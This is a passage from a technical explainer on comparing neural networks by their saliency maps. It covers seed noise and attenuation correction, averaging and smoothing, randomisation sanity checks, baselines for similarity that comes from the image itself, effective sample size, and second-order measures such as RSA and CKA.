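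The result also needs a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the reliabilities. *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error* (Moss, 2019) provides a cautious one that is much more trustworthy in small samples than the usual methods. The formula is only approximate for rank correlations, as *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) points out, and near-zero pixels in random order make the approximation worse.

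The formula gives too high an estimate if two maps share noise. In Li and Ni's simulations, a correlation of 0.3 between the errors raised the estimate by 0.15. Two networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained network can share noise, and so can LIME maps that use the same random masks.

### How much maps change with the seed

Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 copies each of VGG19, ResNet18 and ResNet101 on two sets of photographs. For each image and attribution method, they averaged the 30 maps and calculated each pixel's standard deviation across the copies. Their signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the norm of the average map divided by the norm of the standard deviations.

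The SNR is easier to interpret when converted to a cosine similarity. Two copies have the same average map, so their expected dot product is the squared norm of that map. Each copy's expected squared norm is the same quantity plus the squared norm of the standard deviations. The cosine between two copies is therefore about SNR²/(1 + SNR²), which is close to the reliability if a map's scores average about zero. The table shows the results for Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes, with the cosine calculated from the published SNR.

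| Method | ResNet18: SNR | Implied cosine | ResNet101: SNR | Implied cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 2.36 | 0.85 | 3.17 | 0.91 |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 1.17 | 0.58 | 1.25 | 0.61 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| SmoothGrad, applied to integrated gradients | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
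| Gradient | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| SHAP | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

Even if the average gradient maps of the two architectures were identical, a ResNet18 and a ResNet101 would be expected to reach a correlation of at most about √(0.26 × 0.16), or 0.2. With last-layer Grad-CAM, the limit would be about 0.88. When two networks appear more similar under one attribution method than under another, the difference may thus come largely from seed noise.

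Grad-CAM's advantage probably comes partly from its coarse grid. Woerl and colleagues used images of 128 by 128 pixels, for which the last layer of a standard ResNet has only 4 by 4 cells, so noise between neighbouring pixels can't appear in the map. If most Grad-CAM scores are positive, the cosine also overstates the correlation.

The initial weights account for only some of the noise. When Woerl and colleagues gave all copies of ResNet18 the same initial weights, so that only random choices during training differed, the average SNR for gradients rose from 0.69 to 0.83, which corresponds to a rise in cosine from 0.33 to 0.41. In a separate test on pictures of clothing, with 20 copies of each network, wider networks had less noise and deeper ones had more. A shallow, wide network can therefore seem closer to every other network than a deep one does, only because its maps are less noisy.

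Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, measured consistency in a different way. They took two copies of a network with different seeds, data orders or dropout rates (the share of neurons that training switches off at random), computed maps for the same test images, and trained a simple classifier to guess which copy each map came from. If the classifier's accuracy is M, the formula for the pair is

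consistency = 1 − 2 × |M − 0.5|

Consistency is 100 per cent if the classifier does no better than chance and zero if it is always right. For SHAP maps of DenseNet121, trained to detect fluid in the lungs on chest X-rays, the average consistency was about 33 per cent, so the classifier was right about 83 per cent of the time. The average consistency was 94 per cent for a support vector machine, a kernel method that classifies images by their similarity to training examples.

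These two figures come from different tasks, because the support vector machine classified handwritten digits. On the same digits, the five kinds of single deep network scored between 0 and 7 per cent, which makes the gap even larger. A likely reason is that training a support vector machine is a convex problem, in which different starting points lead to the same solution. Woerl and colleagues also found by far the least noise in networks with a convex training problem.

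A consistency of 33 per cent doesn't mean a correlation of 0.33. If two copies have nearly identical maps, but one always gives a certain corner pixel a slightly higher score, the classifier can separate them perfectly and the consistency is zero. Consistency can also be high when correlation is low. If a second network produced the first one's maps but assigned them to the wrong images, the classifier could not separate the two networks. Watson and colleagues' measure detects small changes, as they intended, but it can't replace reliability in the attenuation formula.

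Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Biomarker Research*, trained ten copies of a network to recognise Alzheimer's disease in three-dimensional brain scans from 166 people with the disease and 512 without. They measured agreement between the copies' maps with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 for identical scores. None of the six attribution methods reached 0.5. However, they sorted the scores in each map from highest to lowest and compared scores with the same rank, wherever they were in the brain. The result therefore shows that the sizes of the scores varied between copies, but it doesn't show whether their locations did. The networks' accuracy was also only 0.75, about the same as labelling everyone healthy if the test set had the same proportions. Better networks might have produced more consistent maps.

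Studies from 2025 and 2026 found similar variation in other settings. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) compared gradient attributions for four copies of networks that plan vehicle routes. The most important stop matched in only about half of the pairs. The most important family of features matched in 95 to 99 per cent of pairs for one type of network, but in about 63 per cent for some others.

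*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) compared SHAP feature rankings across 50 models trained on the same data with different seeds. On a fixed test set, the ranking was unstable for 23 per cent of feature pairs. This rose to 37 per cent when the test set also changed with the seed, so a comparison across seeds needs to use the same test set for every model.

Re Depaolini and Hasson got more encouraging results for most architectures, but their ten copies shared a frozen pretrained network and differed only in the small part added to it. Copies trained entirely from scratch would probably agree less, as those of Woerl and colleagues did.

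### Averaging

Averaging K independent maps divides the variance of the noise by K, which raises the reliability from ρ to

ρ_K = Kρ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

Averaging over three copies of a network raises a reliability of 0.3 to 0.56. Ten copies raise it to 0.81, and 30 raise it to 0.93. In the earlier example of a reversal, averaging over three copies of every network is enough to restore the right order. The pair with a true correlation of 0.9 then has an observed correlation of 0.51, and the pair with a true correlation of 0.5 has an observed correlation of 0.46.

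Averaging helps most when it covers the largest source of noise. In the LIME example, 20 per cent of the variance came from sampling and 40 per cent from the seed. Averaging one run on each of four copies would raise the reliability for the architecture from 0.4 to 0.73, whereas even an unlimited number of runs on one copy would raise it only to 0.5.

Ley, Tang and colleagues tested averaging on five financial datasets in *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023). For each dataset, they trained 1,000 networks that differed only in their initial weights. They compared the five most important features between pairs of single networks and between pairs of four-network ensembles. The table shows the average share of these features that matched, including their sign, for SmoothGrad.

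| Data | Single networks | Ensembles of four |
|---|---|---|
| Home equity loans | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| German credit | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Income | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Credit card default | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| Consumer credit | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Stricter agreement required larger ensembles. For home equity loans, two single networks had the same five features with the same signs in only 6 per cent of cases, and two ensembles of four networks did in 25 per cent. These datasets have between 6 and 90 features, so image maps may need a different number of networks. Woerl and colleagues estimate that 30 copies of an image network raise the SNR by a factor of about 5.5, which is enough to give every method in their study an SNR above 1.

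An average map can also be misleading. If half of an architecture's copies depend on the dog and the other half on the grass, the average map has moderate scores on both, although no single copy depends on both. Correlations between copies would be high within each half and low between the halves, so checking all the pairs before averaging can reveal the split.

### Smoothing and what it removes

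SmoothGrad reduces the variation between similar images. In the ripple example, averaging the gradient over noise much wider than one wave gives a slope of 1, which is the trend. However, SmoothGrad needs many samples, because with too few, sampling error replaces the variation it removes. The gradient has a standard deviation of about 7 around the trend, so an average of 50 samples has a standard error of about 1, as large as the slope.

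SmoothGrad does little to reduce the variation caused by the training seed. In Woerl and colleagues' study, adding SmoothGrad to integrated gradients did not improve the SNR on Imagenette for any of the three architectures. On Ley and colleagues' home equity data, single networks had a top-five agreement of about 0.62 using plain gradients and 0.65 using SmoothGrad. This is expected because SmoothGrad averages saliency maps over images close to the original, while the seed determines which function the network has learned.

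Ley and colleagues therefore tried adding noise to the network's weights and combining the outputs of the altered networks. With 20 altered copies of each network, agreement for plain gradients on the home equity data rose from about 0.62 to 0.74, while accuracy stayed roughly the same. In some of their tests, stronger noise raised agreement further even as accuracy fell. Higher agreement alone does not justify stronger noise, because it may come from damage to the networks.

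Smoothing can also remove real differences. Suppose two architectures share a coarse pattern, and each has its own fine pattern that recurs in every copy. Each pattern has a variance of 1. Seed noise adds a variance of 2 to each map, all of it in the fine detail. The true correlation is 1/2, and the observed correlation is 1/4. Averaging the maps over many copies brings the correlation close to 1/2. A blur that removes all fine detail gives a correlation of 1, because it removes the real differences along with the noise. An analyst who smooths the maps should also report the correlation without smoothing.

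### Same-recipe pairs as a ceiling

An analyst can also leave the correlations uncorrected and report the ceiling for each one, which is the highest value it could have reached given the noise. This requires at least two copies of each network. The average correlation between copies with the same recipe estimates that recipe's reliability, ρ, and the ceiling for two different recipes A and B is √(ρ_A × ρ_B). Suppose copies of architecture A correlate at 0.45, copies of B at 0.60 and copies of C at 0.80. The correlations between single copies of different architectures might be as follows.

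| Pair | Observed correlation | Ceiling | Observed as a share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| B and C | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| A and C | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

B and C have the highest observed correlation, but A and B are closest to their ceiling, and seed noise could account for almost all of the apparent difference between A and B. A's copies correlate more highly with B's than with one another because B's maps are less noisy, so the ceiling has to take into account the reliability of both models' maps.

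The share of the ceiling is the same calculation as the correction by division, so it is just as unstable when reliabilities are low. Reporting the observed correlation alongside the ceiling lets readers see this problem. For example, an observed correlation of 0.04 with a ceiling of 0.05 is almost no evidence of how similar two architectures are. Shared image content can also raise the correlations for both kinds of pair, which brings the share closer to 1.

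Researchers who compare networks with brain recordings use a similar ceiling, and *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (2026) describes how it can come out too high if each participant's data are correlated with a group average that includes that participant. For pure noise, this correlation approaches 1/√n, where n is the number of participants. The same error with ten copies of a network would give a correlation of about 0.32, even if their maps had no pattern in common. Correlating the copies only with one another avoids this.

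The ceiling has to be estimated for the same kind of map, single or averaged, as the comparison uses. Re Depaolini and Hasson measured agreement within an architecture between maps from single copies, but compared architectures using averages of ten maps. If maps from single copies correlated at 0.6, averages of ten would have a reliability of 0.94, so the ceiling for comparing architectures would be much higher than 0.6. This strengthens their finding that different architectures agreed only weakly.

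Their masking maps have no such ceiling, because computing them for all 60 trained copies would have taken about two hours per image. Without one, we can't rule out that two copies of the same architecture would have agreed no better than the different architectures did.

The same problem arises with large networks that are available in only one trained copy and are too expensive to retrain. An analyst can still run LIME or SHAP several times to measure the sampling noise, but can't measure the effect of the training seed. The comparison then applies only to those trained networks, not to their architectures.

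## Similarity that comes from the image and not from the networks

While noise lowers the measured similarity between two networks, the image can raise it. If each map partly reproduces the photograph that both networks received, the maps correlate even when the networks have learned nothing in common. This part of the correlation is the baseline similarity. Without an estimate of it, we can't tell whether a correlation of 0.3 between two networks reflects moderate agreement or none.

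### Why the maps of unrelated networks correlate

Gradient times input and integrated gradients multiply a gradient by the pixel's value or by its difference from a baseline. To isolate the effect of this step, Adebayo and colleagues kept an image x fixed and multiplied it by two vectors of random numbers in place of real gradients. The structure of the image dominated the products, especially when much of the image was blank. If the random numbers are independent and normally distributed around zero, the signed products don't correlate at all, but their absolute values correlate at

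r = (2/π) × Var(|x|) / (E[x²] − (2/π) × E[|x|]²)

where E is the average over the pixels and Var the variance. For a black image with a white drawing on 20 per cent of the pixels, r is 0.58. For a photograph with brightness spread evenly between 0 and 1, it is 0.30. Neither calculation involves a network.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, measured the effect by computing integrated gradients with and without the multiplication by the input. They compared an Inception network's maps before and after replacing its weights with random ones. Without the multiplication, the SSIM between the maps was about half as high. The signed rank correlation was near zero either way. In a language network, the multiplication made little difference, because each token's score sums hundreds of positive and negative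 terms that largely cancel out.

Edges can appear in maps even without the multiplication. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a tiny network that slides one 3 by 3 filter over a grey image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights for the neighbouring positions where the ReLU is active. In an even patch of the image, the same positions are active around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the ReLU switches on or off at some positions and the gradient changes. This happens with almost any filter, so two networks with unrelated random filters both have maps that are flat except near edges.

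The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that the SmoothGrad maps of a randomised network resemble the output of a noisy edge detector rather than pure noise. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) write that people find edges striking, so maps that trace edges look convincing whether or not they reflect the network.

LIME maps also contain outlines, but here they are the borders of the superpixels, which come from the image. *Playing the network backward* (2026) compared LIME maps before and after randomising all the weights of a VGG-16 and a vision transformer. The correlation of gradient histograms was still about 0.86, although the rank correlation was low.

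Photographers also tend to put the main object in the middle, which is why a plain blob in the centre predicted gaze well in Bylinskii and colleagues' data. If the contrast between centre and border accounts for 30 per cent of the variance in each of two saliency maps, and the rest is unrelated, the maps correlate at 0.3.

### Comparing a trained network with a scrambled copy

Each of the tests that Adebayo and colleagues designed to judge attribution methods also compares two networks. The parameter randomisation test compares a trained network with a copy that has random weights. They replaced the weights either cumulatively, from the output layer down to the input until no learned weights were left, or in only one layer at a time. For Inception v3, a network trained on the ImageNet photographs, the cumulative version took 17 steps. They also tested smaller networks on handwritten digits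 and pictures of clothing.

For the data randomisation test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images so that they no longer related to the images. They trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels, though its accuracy on new images was no better than guessing. They then compared its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

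They used four similarity measures: Spearman correlation of the signed scores, Spearman correlation of the absolute scores, SSIM, and the correlation of gradient histograms. They applied the last two only to the ImageNet photographs. Besides the methods already described, they tested guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass, and guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the output of guided backpropagation by a Grad-CAM map.

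| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes substantially | Map changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | High scores become more scattered |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Signed rank correlation falls to about zero, but outlines remain | Signs change, but the shape of the digit remains |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Some change, but scores stay positive on most of the digit |

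Guided Grad-CAM also hardly changed when the weights were random. For a network that estimated children's ages from X-rays of their hands, guided backpropagation produced practically indistinguishable maps whether the network was trained or fully random. Such a method would make any two networks look alike, so it's useless for comparing them.

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that gradients and Grad-CAM pass and that the two guided methods fail, but not all four measures supported this division. On the photographs, the SSIM of Grad-CAM maps stayed about as high as that of the guided methods. Grad-CAM maps are smooth and coarse, which may explain part of the similarity.

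### Objections to the tests

Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, replied in 2018 that their method passes the sanity checks if the scores keep their signs. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) changes the methods by comparing the gradients of all the labels' logits and setting pixels in the saliency map to zero if they are irrelevant to the chosen label. With this change, gradient times input and LRP also pass.

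Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task distorts the result of a sanity check. A handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so a trained and an untrained network may both respond to it. Similar maps would then be correct and would not mean the saliency method is faulty. Many ImageNet photographs have the same problem because they show a single object in the centre.

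They therefore built tasks for which they knew the correct map and expected an untrained network to produce a different one. In one task, a network had to distinguish whole digits from digits with the bottom half deleted. In another, each picture combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. The maps of an untrained network covered both photographs. After training, both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso, so guided backpropagation passed this test despite having failed the original one.

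This result shows that guided backpropagation maps can depend on what a network has learned. It is weaker evidence than a similarity score would be, because Yona and Greenfeld judged example maps by eye. The method is still unsuitable for comparing networks on ordinary photographs, where its maps barely changed.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, blurred the regions with the highest scores and measured how far the network's output fell. By this test, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP were clearly better than gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients. The randomisation test contradicted this result, ranking guided backpropagation below all three.

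The similarity measure used to compare maps before and after randomisation can favour noisy saliency methods. Binder and colleagues prove that, if negative covariance is ruled out, SSIM and Spearman correlation are lowest on average when the two maps are unrelated. A method that returned random noise would therefore get the best possible result. Suppose the recurring parts of the maps before and after randomisation correlate at 0.6 for two methods, one with a reliability of 0.25 and the other with 0.9. By the attenuation formula, the observed correlations are 0.15 and 0.54. The first method appears to pass and the second to fail, although both depend on the image to the same extent.

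The order of randomisation also matters, because when only the upper layers are random, the lower layers still detect the same features, and strong activations tend to remain influential. Binder and colleagues calculate how likely random weights are to reverse this for two equally large groups of neurons, one with activations at least ten times as strong as the other's. If the strong group's total contribution to the next neuron is positive, the probability that the weak group contributes more is at most about 3 per cent. An area with no strong features, such as a lawn, will therefore usually keep low scores.

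Some architectures also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. Randomising one late layer of a ResNet34 left its logits strongly correlated with the originals, so a correct map should hardly change either. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects a method's maps but can't rank the methods that pass. In the version published in 2023, they warn against making the test the primary criterion for choosing a method.

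In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to fix the test. They randomised layers starting from the input, so that no learned features survive below the random layers, and averaged each map over 50 noisy copies of the image. SSIM rose strongly for gradient methods and hardly at all for guided backpropagation, as expected from Binder and colleagues' argument. However, the largest gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 for VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 for ResNet18, so this kind of noise explains little of it.

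The second proposal measures how much more disordered a map becomes when all the weights are random. It avoids the bias towards noise, but it can't provide a baseline for comparing networks because it doesn't measure whether two maps match. No method was consistently best.

### How researchers use the tests now

By 2025–2026, the randomisation test had become a routine minimum requirement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes it as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass and still be uninformative. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the test only as a complementary diagnostic, citing the shortcomings of top-down randomisation. Researchers also apply the test outside image classification. For example, *GNN-VIEW* (Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues, 2026) includes sanity checks with a tool that explains weather forecasts.

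There is still no standard procedure for the randomisation test. *Unifying VXAI* lists versions that randomise the whole network, single layers, or successive layers in either direction. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten layers chosen at random and reports one minus the absolute correlation, which treats a reversed map like an unchanged one. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports both rank and Pearson correlation, and the rank correlation fell more steeply when the classification layer was randomised.

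Different measures can still lead to opposite conclusions about whether training affects a saliency map. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) examines a vision transformer that produces its own saliency map. After full randomisation, the new map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, which, taken alone, would suggest that training hardly mattered. But the top 10 per cent of patches overlapped by only 0.109, about the level expected by chance, and the rank correlation was negative. The cosine similarity was high because the scores in both maps were smooth and non-negative.

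### Three baselines for a comparison of networks

The debate about which attribution methods pass matters less when comparing two trained networks, because the analyst can choose one method and one measure, estimate the baseline for that combination, and report it next to the observed correlation. Three baselines are useful because each accounts for a different kind of similarity.

The most direct baseline uses untrained networks on the same image. For networks A and B, it correlates A's map with the maps of several untrained copies of B, and B's map with those of several untrained copies of A. This estimates the similarity due to the image, the architecture and the attribution method. All layers of the untrained copies should be random, because a partly randomised network retains learned features.

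*What Pixels Are Enough?* gives an example of how high this baseline can be. Its method looks for a mask of pixels sufficient to preserve a network's output. For 100 ImageNet photographs, the masks of a trained network and a fully random copy had an average Pearson correlation of 0.28 and an overlap of 0.04. The paper reasonably takes these low values as evidence that the masks depend on the learned weights. But if the masks of two trained networks had a correlation of 0.30, almost all of it could come from the image.

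The baseline from untrained networks can be too high or too low. Yona and Greenfeld's objection implies that it is too high if an untrained network already responds to the object, because the baseline then includes some similarity that trained networks would have for good reasons. It can be too low if random weights make the maps noisier. Networks trained on shuffled labels are a useful check because they have learned to use the image, although not in a way that works on new images.

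Another baseline is the correlation between A's map of one photograph and B's map of a different one, computed over many pairs of photographs. Only patterns that recur across photographs can contribute to it, such as high scores in the centre or low scores along the border. If A and B correlate at 0.5 on the same photographs and at 0.3 on different ones, much of their similarity does not depend on the particular photograph. This baseline does not remove the effect of edges, because different photographs have edges in different places.

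Partial correlation deals with edges directly. The analyst runs an edge detector on the photograph, which gives a map E without any network, and calculates the correlation that remains between A and B when E is held constant:

r_AB·E = (r_AB − r_AE × r_BE) / √((1 − r_AE²) × (1 − r_BE²))

Suppose the maps of A and B correlate at 0.5 and each correlates at 0.6 with the edges. The edges alone would produce a correlation of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 between the two maps, which leaves 0.14. The edges also account for 36 per cent of the variance in each map, leaving 64 per cent. Dividing 0.14 by √(0.64 × 0.64) = 0.64 gives a partial correlation of 0.22. Predicting each map from the edges with a straight line and correlating the prediction errors gives the same result.

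The correction is incomplete if the edge map poorly matches the edges that affect the saliency maps. Suppose A and B correlate at 0.36 only because each correlates at 0.6 with the ideal edge map. If the analyst's edge map correlates at 0.8 with the ideal one and its errors are random, the partial correlation is 0.17 instead of zero. The edge map should therefore have the same resolution as the saliency maps, and trying more than one edge detector is sensible. Because edge maps usually have no sign, they are most useful for absolute scores.

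Partial correlation can also remove similarity that comes from the networks. If two networks have both learned to recognise dogs by their outline, holding edges constant would remove this shared dependence along with the edges that every network's map contains. The partial correlation therefore measures how similar the maps are apart from edges, which doesn't isolate the similarity due to what the networks learned.

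| Baseline | What it removes | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained networks, same image | Similarity due to the image, the architecture and the attribution method | Untrained networks may respond to the right object, or have noisier maps |
| Trained networks, different images | Patterns common to most images, such as high scores in the centre | Edges and other details of the particular image remain |
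| Partial correlation with an edge map | Similarity that a linear relation to the edges can explain | A poor edge map removes too little, and learned outlines disappear too |

The observed correlation can be judged against the baseline and the ceiling from same-recipe pairs. A correlation of 0.5 is high if the baseline is 0.1 and the ceiling is 0.55, but low if the baseline is 0.45 and the ceiling is 0.9.

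### Why 50,176 pixels are not 50,176 observations

Neighbouring pixels usually have similar scores, even in a map computed pixel by pixel. Treating all 50,176 pixels of a 224 by 224 map as independent would therefore overstate the significance of a correlation between two maps that is slightly above its baseline, as it does for enlarged Grad-CAM maps.

For two unrelated maps, the effective number of observations is approximately

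n_eff = n / Σ ρ_A(d) × ρ_B(d)

where ρ_A(d) is the correlation between pixels of A's map that are separated by the shift d, and the sum covers all shifts in both directions, including zero. Suppose that in both maps this correlation is 0.9 for direct neighbours and falls by a factor of 0.9 with each further step across or down. The sum is then about 91, so the 50,176 pixels are worth about 550 independent ones. The standard deviation of a chance correlation is 0.043 instead of 0.004. A correlation of 0.05 would be 11 standard deviations from zero by the naive count, but only slightly more than one by the corrected count.

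Shuffling the images gives a usable chance distribution, whereas shuffling the pixels destroys the dependence between neighbouring pixels. The analyst pairs each of network A's maps with network B's map of another, randomly chosen photograph, averages the correlations and repeats this several thousand times. The p-value is the share of repetitions whose average is at least as high as the average for the correct pairs. Every map stays intact, so the dependence between its pixels is the same in the real and the shuffled pairs. This tests whether the similarity is specific to each image, but the edges in the photograph could still be the cause.

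Even a correct test on one photograph applies only to that photograph. A claim about how two networks treat photographs in general requires resampling the images. If the probe set has 1,000 images, the analyst draws 1,000 of them with replacement, recalculates the average correlation minus the baseline, and repeats the process to get a confidence interval. The analyst should calculate the baseline from the same draw, because images with strong edges tend to raise both numbers. If several images show the same scene, the analyst should draw them together.

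A claim about architectures also requires resampling the training runs. Suppose the correlation between A and B has a standard deviation of 0.2 across images and 0.1 across independent pairs of trained copies. With 100 images and three pairs, the standard error of the average is √(0.2²/100 + 0.1²/3) = 0.061. Using 10,000 images would lower it only to 0.058, while using twelve pairs with 100 images would lower it to 0.035. Three copies of A and three of B form nine pairs, but these are not independent because each copy appears in three of them. The analyst should therefore resample whole copies of each network and keep all the correlations between the copies drawn.

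## Comparing networks by how their maps vary across images

Pixel correlation compares two networks' maps of the same photograph. A second-order comparison first measures how much each network's own maps differ between photographs, records those differences in a representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM), and then compares the two networks' RDMs. The pixels in one network's maps therefore don't need to correspond to those in the other's.

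### Representational similarity analysis

The method comes from neuroscience, where a brain recording and a computer model have no neurons in common. Kriegeskorte and colleagues proposed representational similarity analysis (RSA) for such comparisons in 2008. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe the usual procedure. Researchers present the same stimuli to both systems, measure the distance between the activity patterns for every pair of stimuli, collect each system's distances in an RDM, and correlate the two RDMs. For saliency maps, the analyst uses maps in place of activity patterns:

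D(i, j) = 1 − r(Mᵢ, Mⱼ)

Here Mᵢ and Mⱼ are the same network's maps of images i and j. The RDM is symmetric, and its diagonal is zero because every map is identical to itself. For n images, this leaves n(n − 1)/2 informative entries above the diagonal. The RSA score is the correlation between these entries in the two RDMs. Kriegeskorte and colleagues used Spearman correlation, according to *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021), but Pearson correlation is also common.

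Suppose two networks, A and B, process photographs of two dogs and a car, and each map has four pixels.

| Image | Map of A | Map of B | Correlation between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dog | (3, 2, 1, 0) | (1, 3, 0, 2) | 0.0 |
| Second dog | (3, 1, 2, 0) | (2, 3, 0, 1) | 0.0 |
| Car | (1, 0, 3, 2) | (3, 0, 1, 2) | 0.2 |

At first order, the networks have almost nothing in common. Each entry in an RDM is one minus the correlation between two maps. Because all the maps contain the same four scores in different orders, this equals the sum of the squared differences divided by 10. A's maps of the two dogs differ by 0, 1, −1 and 0, so their dissimilarity is 2/10, or 0.2. The other entries are calculated the same way.

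| Pair of images | RDM of A | RDM of B |
|---|---|---|
| First dog and second dog | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| First dog and car | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Second dog and car | 1.0 | 1.2 |

Both columns have a mean of 0.93. The deviations from the mean are (−0.73, 0.67, 0.07) for A and (−0.73, 0.47, 0.27) for B. Their products add up to 0.87, and their squares add up to 0.99 for A and 0.83 for B, so the RSA score is 0.87/√(0.99 × 0.83), or 0.96. Each network has similar maps for the two dogs and a different map for the car, although the two networks depend on different pixels.

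Three images are too few for a reliable comparison because they give only three entries, which can come in six orders, so two unrelated networks would have the same order one time in six. Fifty images give 1,225 entries, but these are not independent, because each image appears in 49 of them. To test an RSA score, the analyst should repeatedly shuffle the images of one network, which moves whole rows and columns of its RDM together, and recalculate the score each time.

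RSA is less sensitive than pixel correlation to some kinds of noise. If sampling noise in LIME lowers the reliability of every map to 0.3, a true correlation of 0.5 between two networks' maps shrinks to 0.15. Within each network, the correlations between maps of different images also shrink to 30 per cent of their true values, but this uniform scaling does not affect the correlation between the two networks' RDMs. The noise still adds a small random error to each RDM entry, which is larger for maps with few independent pixels. RSA loses its advantage if the noise is much stronger for some images than for others.

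Two networks can also agree at first order and disagree at second order. Suppose that 90 per cent of the variance in every map of both networks comes from the same bright patch in the centre, and the rest is unrelated noise. The two networks' maps of the same photograph then correlate at 0.9, but so do either network's maps of any two photographs. Every entry in both RDMs is close to 0.1, and the small differences between entries are random, so the RSA score is about zero.

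### Mirrored maps

Suppose a third network, M, produces the same maps as A, but flipped left to right. Something close to this could happen with portraits if A depends on the left eye and M on the right. If A's map is a 10 by 10 grid with a five-pixel bar in the second column, M's map has the bar in the ninth column, and the correlation between the two maps is −0.05. But flipping the maps of two images rearranges their pixels in the same way, so the correlation between them stays the same. A and M therefore have identical RDMs, and their RSA score is exactly 1.

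The same is true of any other rearrangement of the pixels, as long as it is the same for every image. Klabunde and colleagues explain that, in general, a transformation that leaves a network's similarity table unchanged can't affect a score computed from that table. *C²M³* (2024) shows this for activations. It reordered the neurons of five trained copies of a ResNet20 so that they lined up better across copies. The Euclidean distances between the copies' activations fell considerably, but a second-order measure stayed exactly the same.

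This is clearly a strength for activations, because the order of neurons is arbitrary. It can also help with maps whose positions do not correspond. If one network receives a crop and another the whole photograph, the misalignment can greatly lower the correlation between gradient maps, but it hardly changes either RDM. The maps can also have different sizes. For 50 images, a network with 7 by 7 Grad-CAM maps and one with 14 by 14 maps both produce a 50 by 50 RDM without resizing.

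However, RSA doesn't show which part of the image each network depends on, so it would not distinguish A from M. It should therefore be used alongside pixel correlation, not as a replacement.

### Centred kernel alignment

Kornblith and colleagues proposed another second-order measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), in 2019. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures for neural networks, counts it among the most commonly used. The linear version takes a matrix X with one row per image and one column per pixel. The analyst subtracts the network's average map from every row and computes the table K = XXᵀ, which contains the dot product of every pair of maps. If L is the same table for the other network, then

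CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where the sums cover all pairs of images, including each image with itself. This is the cosine similarity of the two tables. It ignores the order of the pixels, like RSA, so A and M have a CKA of 1. Unlike RSA with correlation dissimilarity, it gives more weight to images whose maps have large scores. If the size of the scores is arbitrary, as it often is for gradients, the analyst should divide each map by its norm first.

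For the two dogs and the car, the CKA of A and B is 0.98. This is close to the RSA score of 0.96, but the two measures have different baselines. There are six ways to pair A's three images with B's, and only one is correct. Over all six pairings, the RSA score averages exactly zero, while CKA averages 0.59.

With more pixels, this bias can become extreme. Suppose two networks each produce 50 maps of 50,176 pixels, and every score is independent noise with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The dot product of a map with itself is about 50,176, because it is a sum of 50,176 squares. The dot product of two different maps has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of √50,176, or 224, because its positive and negative terms largely cancel out. Each network's table is therefore close to 50,176 times the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Subtracting the average map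 turns the ones into 0.98 and the zeros into −0.02 in both tables. CKA is close to 1 because the tables are almost the same, even though the maps are unrelated.

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, cite an approximation for this baseline. If both networks have p independent pixels per map, it simplifies to

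CKA for unrelated maps ≈ p / (p + n + 1)

The table applies the formula to three kinds of map. The middle column is for a smooth map whose 50,176 pixels are equivalent to only about 550 independent ones, as in the earlier example of neighbouring pixels with similar scores.

| Number of images | 50,176 independent pixels | 550 independent pixels | 49 independent cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.999 | 0.92 | 0.49 |
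| 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

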